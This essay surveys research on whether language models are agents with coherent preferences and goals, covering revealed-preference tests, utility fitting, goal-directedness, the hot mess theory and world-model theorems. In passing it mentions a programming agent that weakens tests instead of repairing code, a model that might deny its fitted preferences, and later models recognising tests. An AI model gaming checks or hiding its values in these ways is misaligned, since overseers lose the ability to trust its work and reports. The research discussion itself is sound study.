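In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope gave another reason for studying people that does not depend on models imitating them. A common exercise in AI safety was to design an AI that wants as many diamonds as possible. Theorists tended to start from an idealised mathematical agent and ask how to define "diamond" for it. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so a process that leads to such caring must exist, while nobody knows whether the mathematical agent could be made to care. More generally, people are the only general intelligences known to have acquired values, and they did so largely by learning.

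Turner and Pope were interested in how values form within a lifetime. A person's genes cannot contain a description of their future children or friends. The genes supply fairly crude rewards, and most people come to care about particular individuals through these rewards and years of experience. A theory of how this works might show which rewards and experiences produce which values in other learners.

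One objection in the discussion that followed was that evolution gave people empathy because it helped their ancestors, and an AI will not undergo the same selection. Turner and Pope's side replied that selection explains why people have a certain learning process but not how it works. Somebody who understood the process could build it without repeating its history, as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without evolving a bird.

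A second objection was that people may treat one another decently largely because they are roughly equal in strength. They treat animals much worse, and a person who had always been able to destroy any opponent might not turn out kind. The reply was that many parents love their small children despite having enormous power over them, and that some people care deeply about animals. We should find out how this happens before deciding that it could not happen in a powerful AI. The same principles might apply, as the aerodynamics of bird flight also applies to aircraft that lift far more than any bird can.

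The comparison with birds shows that a principle can work beyond the limits of the example it was drawn from, but not that human kindness depends on a principle that would still work at much greater power. Engineers could test a wing at many sizes and speeds, but nobody has a comparable way to test kindness. Some of what restrains people is also outside them, so a study of how individuals form values would miss it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, and that AI systems are not yet under such constraints.

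The history of flight is also less favourable to Turner and Pope than it seems. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips, and decided that a flying machine should turn by banking in the same way. But he found out how to do it with artificial wings when he idly twisted a long cardboard box in the bicycle shop. He got only the goal from birds, whereas Turner and Pope hope to get the mechanism from people too. Critics in the discussion doubted that psychology has a full mechanical explanation of anything yet.

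The argument also depends on learned systems forming values in a similar way to humans. Language models offer some support, since they learn concepts by prediction before rewards shape their behaviour, and Turner suggested that human values may depend on a similar order of events. But a child gets hungry, acts and receives rewards from the first day, while a base model is trained on a large amount of text before it receives any reward. The persona selection model could be right even if Turner and Pope are wrong, because a model could learn to produce a character with human values through a process quite unlike growing up.

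One commenter proposed testing any general theory of intelligent agents by asking whether it can describe a human being, and thought that many theories would fail. Those that fail typically don't allow for beings that are as capable as people and also get along as well as people do. For example, people could deceive one another far more often than they do, so a theory in which every capable agent deceives whenever it would benefit from doing so is incomplete.

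By this test, expected utility theory can describe the Dutch households and the people who make the Allais choices only by treating some of their behavior as error. The ideal version of the belief-desire-intention architecture fails outright because it requires agents to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does. The definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde passes easily because it was written to describe living things.

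A theory of agency can fit humans and animals because it assumes one body, one memory and one chooser, but it will then be hard to apply to an agent that leaves its work to a duplicate and ends its own run. Gandy's principles for machines covered Turing's human clerk as a special case. Similarly, a theory that covered both people and language models would have to treat a person as the special case in which the learned dispositions, the memory and the body all belong to a single individual.

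## What tests made for people and animals find in language models

Economists and psychologists infer what people and animals want from what they choose and how long they keep trying. Researchers now give language models similar tests. Unlike with a person or an animal, they can ask a model the same question a hundred times without its remembering earlier answers, return it to an earlier point in a task, or offer it the same choice in different words. This makes the experiments easier to run, but it changes what some of them measure.

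### A language model on a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT, the same GARP test of consistent choice that the Dutch households and the worms took. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. Each set of 25 decisions covered one kind of choice: between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between money for oneself and for a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each set 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

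They also tried two variations. One inverted how the prices were stated, writing "0.5 points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = 2 units", which leaves the budget unchanged. The other offered eleven ready-made bundles instead of a free choice. The table shows the average efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions.

| Choice | People | Model | Model, prices turned round | Model, eleven bundles |
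|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the usual wording, the model was slightly more consistent than people. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). But when the prices were stated the other way round, the model became less consistent than people had been with the usual wording. People's consistency also fell under both variations, though by less.

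The high scores do not require anything like deliberation. The utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's food choices implies that the model buys nearly four times as much meat as tomatoes when meat costs half as much. A rule of this kind let the worms pass GARP without comparing bundles. When the prices were turned round, the model mostly stopped following the rule. In the decisions about a stranger, it even tended to buy more of a good when its price was higher. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model fell back on phrases common in text about sharing, such as "50-50 split".

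It is also unclear whose preferences the test measured. The instructions told the model to act as "a human decision maker", so the choices may reflect that character's preferences. But when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with only an elementary education, neither the consistency nor the fitted tastes changed noticeably, although both differ between such groups of real people. So the model's consistency probably came from how it handled this form of question rather than from the tastes of the person it was playing.

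The comparison with 347 people also treats each of the 100 runs as an individual. The runs' tastes varied much less than the people's, as one would expect from copies of one model. The average score is better evidence about GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, than about a population of AI decision-makers.

### From pairs of choices to a utility function

In a much larger study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about the state of the world instead of shopping. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over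 the other.

They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In the kind of statistical model they used, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 0.84 for 1. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and another outcome has 0. If both variances are 0.5, the square root of their sum is 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, the square root is 2, and the probability falls to about 69 per cent. A computer adjusts every outcome's average and variance until the predicted probabilities match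 the observed ones as closely as possible. If no set of numbers fits well, the preferences are not coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad examination of knowledge, and found several changes as the scores rose:

- **Decisiveness:** the models chose the same outcome more reliably across repetitions.
- **Cycles:** the models less often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples contained a cycle, whereas random choices would produce one in a quarter of them.
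- **Fit:** the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices.
- **Lotteries:** the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.
- **Means and ends:** the models increasingly valued situations according to the outcomes they were likely to lead to.

In one respect, this test was harder than the ones people usually take. Someone answering a long questionnaire can remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, but the models' answers came from separate conversations, with no access to one another. Random answers, or reactions to each question in isolation, would not have fitted together so well, so something in the weights must have kept the answers consistent.

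It is less certain what that was. Different models' utilities became more alike as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text. A model that had learned how people generally rank outcomes, and reported that ranking when asked, would produce the same results. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the training text includes economics textbooks and accounts of people's economic behaviour, but they resist the conclusion that economists can simply apply their existing models of people to AI agents.

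Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that the utilities reflect more than a style of answering questionnaires. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They could also predict the utilities from activity inside the models. But the models only stated their choices, and a model gives up nothing by preferring a parrot, whereas the worms and the Dutch subjects gave something up with each choice. It also isn't clear who would receive the parrot, since the copy of the model that answers stops running after one letter.

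The forced choice also creates some of the completeness that the study tested for, since a model limited to "A" or "B" cannot answer that it has no view. Averaging over the two orders hides another kind of inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and count as indifferent, although one could equally say that its preference reversed whenever the options were swapped.

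### What a neutral answer changes

In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with the same model, GPT-4o. The model again produced a ranking on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country in each pair. When the researchers added a middle point for "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison among the eleven countries.

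Despite this result, the model must have had some systematic tendency, because random choices would not have produced a ranking. The tendency could have been a weak one that mattered only because the format ruled out a tie, as when someone who likes tea and coffee equally still takes tea whenever a host insists on an answer. Developers could also have trained the model to give the neutral answer. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they did not directly test the ratio of ten to one. But a claim that a model has "deeply ingrained" values should hold up under a change as small as an extra answer, and this claim did not.

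Other changes of format had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either listed the answers in reverse order or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the surveys. In a second experiment, the models compared pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist letters. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

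Wording also affects how people answer surveys, and Khan and colleagues chose several of their variations for that reason. But they did not give the reworded questions to people, so their results do not show how much more sensitive the models are. Chen and colleagues made that comparison and found that the older model was clearly worse than people. Khan and colleagues add that surveys of models may still be reliable in some narrower circumstances.

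The findings of Khan and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues partly because the two groups varied different things. Mazeika and colleagues mostly changed the outcomes while keeping the form of the question, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the form and kept the subject. A model can rank hundreds of outcomes consistently in one format and rank them differently in another. GPT-3.5-Turbo had already behaved this way with its budgets. Economists face this problem with people too, but a worm's choices cannot depend on wording because its test has none.

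All these experiments used models released by early 2025. Hadfield and Koh warn that what researchers know about one generation of models may not hold for the next, and a later model could easily be less sensitive to wording or better at recognising these tests.

### Trying and being able

A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

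GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that reaches this result scores 1, even if the result is poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In the simplest task, a model picks two blocks to build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is inexact. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could reach 19 centimetres if it measured as carefully as it can, but actually reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5.

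To find what the model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. In harder tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build these towers while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

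They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured less when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

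The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower specified for it, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

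Psychologists measure motivation in people in a similar way, by seeing how long they continue a task with diminishing returns. Persistence takes time and effort from a person and energy from an animal, so it reveals how much they value the goal. A model gives up nothing comparable when it takes another measurement. It may stop early because developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, in which case a low score on the towers shows that it is pursuing a different aim. High persistence can mislead too, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these kept inventing the program's replies.

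*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which try to read goal-related information from a model's internal activity. The agent it tested coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with goals that were steps towards other goals. But goal-like cues irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. Someone who saw only the resulting detours might mistake the distraction for a second goal.

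### Long tasks and lasting goals

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July message board, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to one half. METR cautions that its tasks are mostly software problems with a clear standard of success, and are tidier than much real work.

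Completing a long task is good evidence of sustained goal pursuit. A model that spends hours repairing a program must keep track of what it has tried, detect when a repair breaks something else, and return to the original fault. If each step were only a plausible reaction to the last few lines of text, errors would soon add up. Failure is much weaker evidence against sustained goal pursuit, because the model may have been working steadily towards the goal but lacked necessary knowledge.

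But success does not show that the model has a goal of its own that it keeps from one task to the next. Someone saving for a house brings that aim to a salary negotiation, a shopping trip and a choice of holiday. A language model that repairs a program in one run and plans a holiday in another gets both goals from its users. To detect a lasting goal, researchers would have to give the model many unrelated tasks and check whether it kept steering them towards the same result without any user asking for it. Neither METR's measure nor that of Everitt and colleagues does this, since both score the model only on the goal in its instructions.

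### Are cleverer things more coherent?

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because people are intelligent yet often undermine their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory, and asked colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to help him test it.

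Four people drew up lists of AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations, with 60 entries in all. Five judges ranked the entries by intelligence. Six other judges ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour. None of the judges knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. At the same level of intelligence, AI models seemed much less coherent than living things.

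The survey measured the impressions of a few people with similar training. Its judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood that term differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that clever creatures may only look incoherent. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the reasons for the crow's behavior.

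Even if the pattern is real, we can infer little from it about how much a system can achieve. Sohl-Dickstein suggested thinking of a system's effectiveness as its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 30. Similarly, a reader, Jakub, thinks it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings than how coherent it is (*notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*).

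### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and others later replaced the judges with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts. *Bias* is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors:

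error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and each of three models answers it four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

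The model that always answers 13 and the one that alternates between 7 and 13 are equally inaccurate, but the first would look like it was pursuing the wrong target, while the second would look like it was making accidental errors.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this split to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took.

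The difficulty of the questions could explain why longer runs are more incoherent, because models reason longer about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so long reasoning does not seem to cause incoherence by itself. A run may become long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, or each extra step may add another chance for it to go wrong.

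The effect of model size on coherence varied. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose noisily. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

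A model can score higher on this measure while becoming less erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, its total error is 20 and its incoherence is 0.2. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its total error is only 4, but its incoherence is 0.75. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with the example of a model whose variance is a thousandth and whose bias is a millionth, which would be extremely "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong. A rock would be extremely coherent, because it always does the same thing.

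The objection is right about safety. A model that seldom errs but has a bad goal can still be dangerous, even if variance accounts for a high share of its remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers, and believed that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right things. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are more useful as a description of how those models failed at long tasks, which was often in a different way each time.

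Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. For the larger model in the example, averaging three answers would cut variance from 3 to 1 and incoherence to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini. However, an agent carrying out a task can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be averaged.

These results also don't contradict the finding that preferences become more coherent as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues asked for single-letter answers and checked whether many of them were consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues mostly studied multi-step problems and measured what kind of error remained. A model could have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a long task, just as a person can have firm preferences among holidays and still make different packing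 mistakes each time.

The greatest difference from tests on people is the repetition. Nobody can return one person to the same starting point 30 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the models'. The nearest equivalent would be to give the task to 30 people with identical pasts. If they repaired a program in 30 different ways, that would not show that any of them lacked a stable goal, since each might have followed one plan throughout. The variance that Hägele and colleagues measure is between copies of a model, so it doesn't show how coherent each copy was.

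### Three explanations of a failed test

GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself when prices were reworded. The most obvious explanation was that it had no preferences and was not an agent in the economist's sense. On this view, it had learned a pattern that worked for one kind of question and failed when the question changed. If so, no other test of the model should reveal stable preferences. The results with reworded prices and neutral answers fit this explanation fairly well. The July agents fit it less well, since they worked towards the same ends for days and changed methods when one failed.

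The researchers may also have tested the wrong unit. Answers from many separate conversations are evidence about the weights, or about a character that the weights reliably produce. Those answers could be inconsistent even if each running copy consistently pursued its own goal. Or the weights might give all the copies the same preferences among outcomes, while each copy lost track of its task after an hour. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same choices in separate conversations and in one long run with notes. If the contradictions appeared only between conversations, the running copy would be the better candidate for an agent.

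A test may also be a poor fit for every real agent. People make the Allais choices and answer surveys differently when the wording changes, yet nobody concludes that they are not agents. A model's failure therefore means little until people have taken the same test under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues' experiment is valuable because it makes this comparison. People also became less consistent when the prices were turned round, so the test may be partly responsible for the model's failure. But the model's scores fell further than people's did, and the test cannot explain that difference.

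Failures of goal-directedness need the same treatment. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once. It may not really have been trying to build a good tower, or its developers may have trained it to be brief, or perhaps hardly anyone measures five blocks repeatedly when the task seems unimportant. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the same low score in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch people build the same towers and vary how much the model's training rewarded short answers.

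## Choosing another starting point for a theory of agency

Theorists who doubt that people and animals are good models for learned systems can look for other models, state conditions that any agent must meet, or work out how living things differ from agents in general. Whichever they choose, they need reasons for applying their conclusions to learned systems, just as Gandy needed new reasons from physics to extend Turing's definition to machines. Otherwise the conclusions may hold only for what they studied.

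### Firms, markets and trained models

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the AI alignment researcher discusses agency in the bacterium *E. coli* and in financial markets. Firms and markets are useful examples because they have features that no single animal has. A firm can replace every employee over thirty years and still carry out its contracts. It can also split in two, merge with a rival, or have several owners who want different things.

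Suppose Ann and Ben own a shop and must both agree before it moves. Ann wants low rent, Ben wants many customers, and each gives three possible sites a score out of ten.

| Site | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 5 |
| South | 5 | 10 |
| East | 4 | 9 |

A shop in East will move to South, since both owners gain. Ann would veto a move from North to South, and Ben would veto a move from South to North. These vetoes don't mean that the shop is indifferent between North and South. If it were, it would prefer North to East, as it prefers South to East, but Ben would veto the move from East to North. No single utility function describes the shop, and where it ends up depends on where it started. Still, nobody can use it as a money pump, because every move it accepts leaves both owners better off.

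In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) uses an argument of this kind to suggest that we should describe an agent's goals by a set of utilities, one for each part of the agent. He thinks this fits human values surprisingly well. The shop is an example of an agent that can avoid exploitation without complete preferences, a possibility that is easy to overlook when the only example is one person choosing.

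Markets let us work out probabilities from prices. Suppose a share will be worth $90, $100 or $110 when its options expire, and ignore interest. An option to buy the share for $100 will be worth $10 if the share ends at $110 and nothing otherwise. If that option costs $2, the implied chance of $110 is 0.2. An option to buy at $90 will be worth $20 if the share ends at $110, $10 if it ends at $100, and nothing if it ends at $90. If it costs $9, the chance *q* of $100 satisfies 20 · 0.2 + 10 · *q* = 9, so *q* is 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for $90. No trader has to believe these numbers. The prices are informative because traders profit from correcting mistakes, and those who keep getting prices wrong have less money to trade with. But people also pay extra for protection against a crash, so the numbers mix what traders believe with what they want, as Ramsey's bets did.

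Firms and markets consist largely of people, so they are not independent evidence about agency. Studying them can show which assumptions a theory could drop, but it gives us no reason to think that the rest of the theory applies to a language model.

Theorists can study trained models directly by copying them, rewinding them and looking inside. For example, they can use a probe to read the position in a board game from a network's internal activity, then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change to match. But it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out.

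Conclusions about the models studied don't require a new exemplar, but researchers have to ask again whether one is needed with each new training method. Current language models also learned from much the same human text, so features they share may come from that text and not from anything agents have in common. Researchers who search a network for its goals must already have some idea of what a goal looks like.

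### What selection for performance requires

Wentworth's main proposal starts from selection processes instead of an exemplar. In *Selection Theorems*, johnswentworth (2021) asks what kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, the training of a network or competition for profit, tends to produce across a broad range of environments. A *selection theorem* is a mathematical result that answers part of this question.

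One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting. Suppose investors can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and each stakes a fixed fraction of their money every time. Those who stake a fifth will typically grow richer by about 2 per cent per bet. Those who stake half will typically lose about 3 per cent per bet, even though the odds favour them. After enough bets, investors who stake about a fifth will almost certainly hold nearly all the money. They act as if maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, whatever they were thinking. The argument depends only on facts about the bet and about who ends up with the money, so it applies to programs as well as people.

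But the result depends on how the selection works. An investor who stakes everything on each of ten bets ends with 6.2 times the starting money on average, but this average comes from the 0.6 per cent of such investors who win every time. The rest lose everything and drop out of the market. If a developer instead trains a program by rewarding its average winnings over many separate runs, training would favour staking everything, because a run that ends in ruin doesn't destroy the program's weights. A theorem about evolution or markets may therefore not hold for a trained system, and someone has to check that training selects in the way the theorem assumes.

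Most existing selection theorems are about behaviour. Wentworth also wants to know whether selected agents contain separate parts for modelling the world, holding goals and planning. He expects progress from studying broad and robust solutions. A solution is broad if small changes to the genome or the weights do little harm, which makes it easier for a blind search to find. It is robust if it still works after a small change in its surroundings. Both properties matter in gradient descent as well as in evolution, so a proof based on them could apply directly to learned systems.

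Living things have fairly separate parts, or modules. For instance, biologists can alter specific genes so that a fly grows legs in place of its antennae. Simulated evolution also produces modular systems when the task keeps changing in a modular way. Wentworth suspects that modularity makes a solution broader. One reader, Charlie Steiner, suggested nearly the opposite, that modules let a small mutation make a large but usable change, such as an extra body segment.

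Wentworth also supports his suspicion with a calculation, but it seems to point the other way. For a system with two parameters, he measures the shape of a peak in performance by:

*f*₁₁ · *f*₂₂ − *f*₁₂²

Here *f*₁₁ and *f*₂₂ measure how sharply performance curves as each parameter changes alone, and *f*₁₂ measures how much the two interact. A larger interaction makes the expression smaller, which means a broader peak. For example, if only the sum of the two parameters matters, we can raise one and lower the other equally without loss, so the peak becomes a long ridge. Wentworth concludes the opposite, that peaks are broadest when parameters interact little, so the simulations are better evidence for modularity than this calculation.

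Selection theorems could supply the kind of argument needed to change the exemplar, because they can be about training itself. But in 2021, most of the programme's theorems about what is inside an agent were ones Wentworth still hoped someone would prove.

### The world-model theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, which people often summarise as saying that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem counts even a fixed response as a model, such as taking the same action in every situation, and they prove a more informative result.

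*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including simulators and systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, *P̂*, of the true probability, *P*, that a given action in a given state of the surroundings leads to a given next state.

A goal in their theory is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, sets how far it may fall short of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

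The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The surroundings have finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions.
2. The agent can get from any state to any other.
3. The probabilities do not change over time.
4. The agent sees the full state of its surroundings and always acts the same way when given the same goal and history.
5. The agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1.

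If these hold, we can work out an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.09. At depth 10,001 it is at most about 0.009. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The model may be inaccurate for rare events, however. At depth 101 with the same failure rate, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be wrong by 0.006, six times the probability itself.

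The proof works by giving the agent choices and observing when its choice changes. Suppose a robot can press a faulty switch that turns on a light with probability 0.3. We tell it to press the switch ten times and offer it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and succeed if the light comes on at most *r* times, or turn right first and succeed if it comes on more than *r* times.

| *r* | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right | Best turn |
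|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

Someone who sees only that the robot changes from right to left at *r* = 3 can infer that the switch works between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time. With 1,000 presses, the range would be only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. An imperfect robot may turn the wrong way when the two chances are close. This blurs the point of change, so the error depends on δ.

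Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next moment does not need a world model. To turn on a light immediately, a robot only has to know which switch is most likely to work, and it will choose the same switch whether its chance of working is 30 or 90 per cent.

They tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the fifth assumption did not hold in any useful form. The method still recovered accurate probabilities on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

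### Whether the theorem covers language-model agents

The theorem requires an agent to be competent, but not to have the coherent preferences Savage required. A language model that makes contradictory shopping choices could still qualify. Its goals can come from a user, and it needs neither a body nor a stake in the result. The theorem therefore avoids many of the problems that made theories based on living things hard to apply.

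Language-model agents still break most of the assumptions. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file or sends an email cannot return to the earlier state. Other people change the files it is working on. It sees only what its tools return, and it usually chooses its words partly at random. The competence assumption is also unverified. METR's time horizons measure how often models complete tasks of a given length, but not how close they come to the best possible result on every goal of a given depth.

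*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every either-or choice would have a failure rate of at most one half, but its choices would reveal nothing about the world.

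Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. We can ask the robot to choose between making the faulty switch work once and seeing it fail several times in a row. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot prefers them to one success, which has a probability of 0.3. Four failures in a row have a probability of 0.24, so it prefers one success to those. From these two choices, we can infer that the switch's chance of working is between about 28 and 32 per cent, a narrower range than ten presses gave.

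The extension to agents that see only part of their surroundings is less convincing. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice and can then move at random until it succeeds or fails, perhaps without knowing which. Cifuentes concedes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result can also fail if we state goals in terms of what the agent observes, since an agent that sees the same thing everywhere never needs to know the underlying probabilities.

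Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of prediction tasks, and allows it to act at random and see only part of its surroundings. He proves that such an agent needs memory when the same observation can call for different predictions. Suppose a programming agent reads that all its tests passed. The program works with probability 0.8 if the agent repaired it earlier, and 0.2 if the agent weakened the tests instead. An agent that has forgotten which it did must make the same prediction in both cases, so it will be right half the time if they are equally common. One that remembers can be right 80 per cent of the time. The memory can be in a brain or a text file, so the argument applies to language-model agents without comparing them to animals.

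Nayebi also says that internal variables that track changing conditions are like emotions, though only in their function. Even that seems overstated, since a heating system with a summer setting has such a variable too.

### How much do general conditions predict?

We may learn little about a particular agent from a condition that covers every agent. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the world-model theorem, although it does no planning. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the agent's rule for choosing actions contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The goals are also inputs to the theorem, so it cannot show which goals a system would pursue if nobody gave it any, which is a serious gap for someone worried about what an AI system wants.

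Nayebi makes the related point that no such theorem can show that an agent must track differences its tasks never test. To predict what a language model contains, we would therefore need to know which tasks its training tested and how well it does on them. This makes the theorems less general than they look, but also more useful, because developers can find out both.

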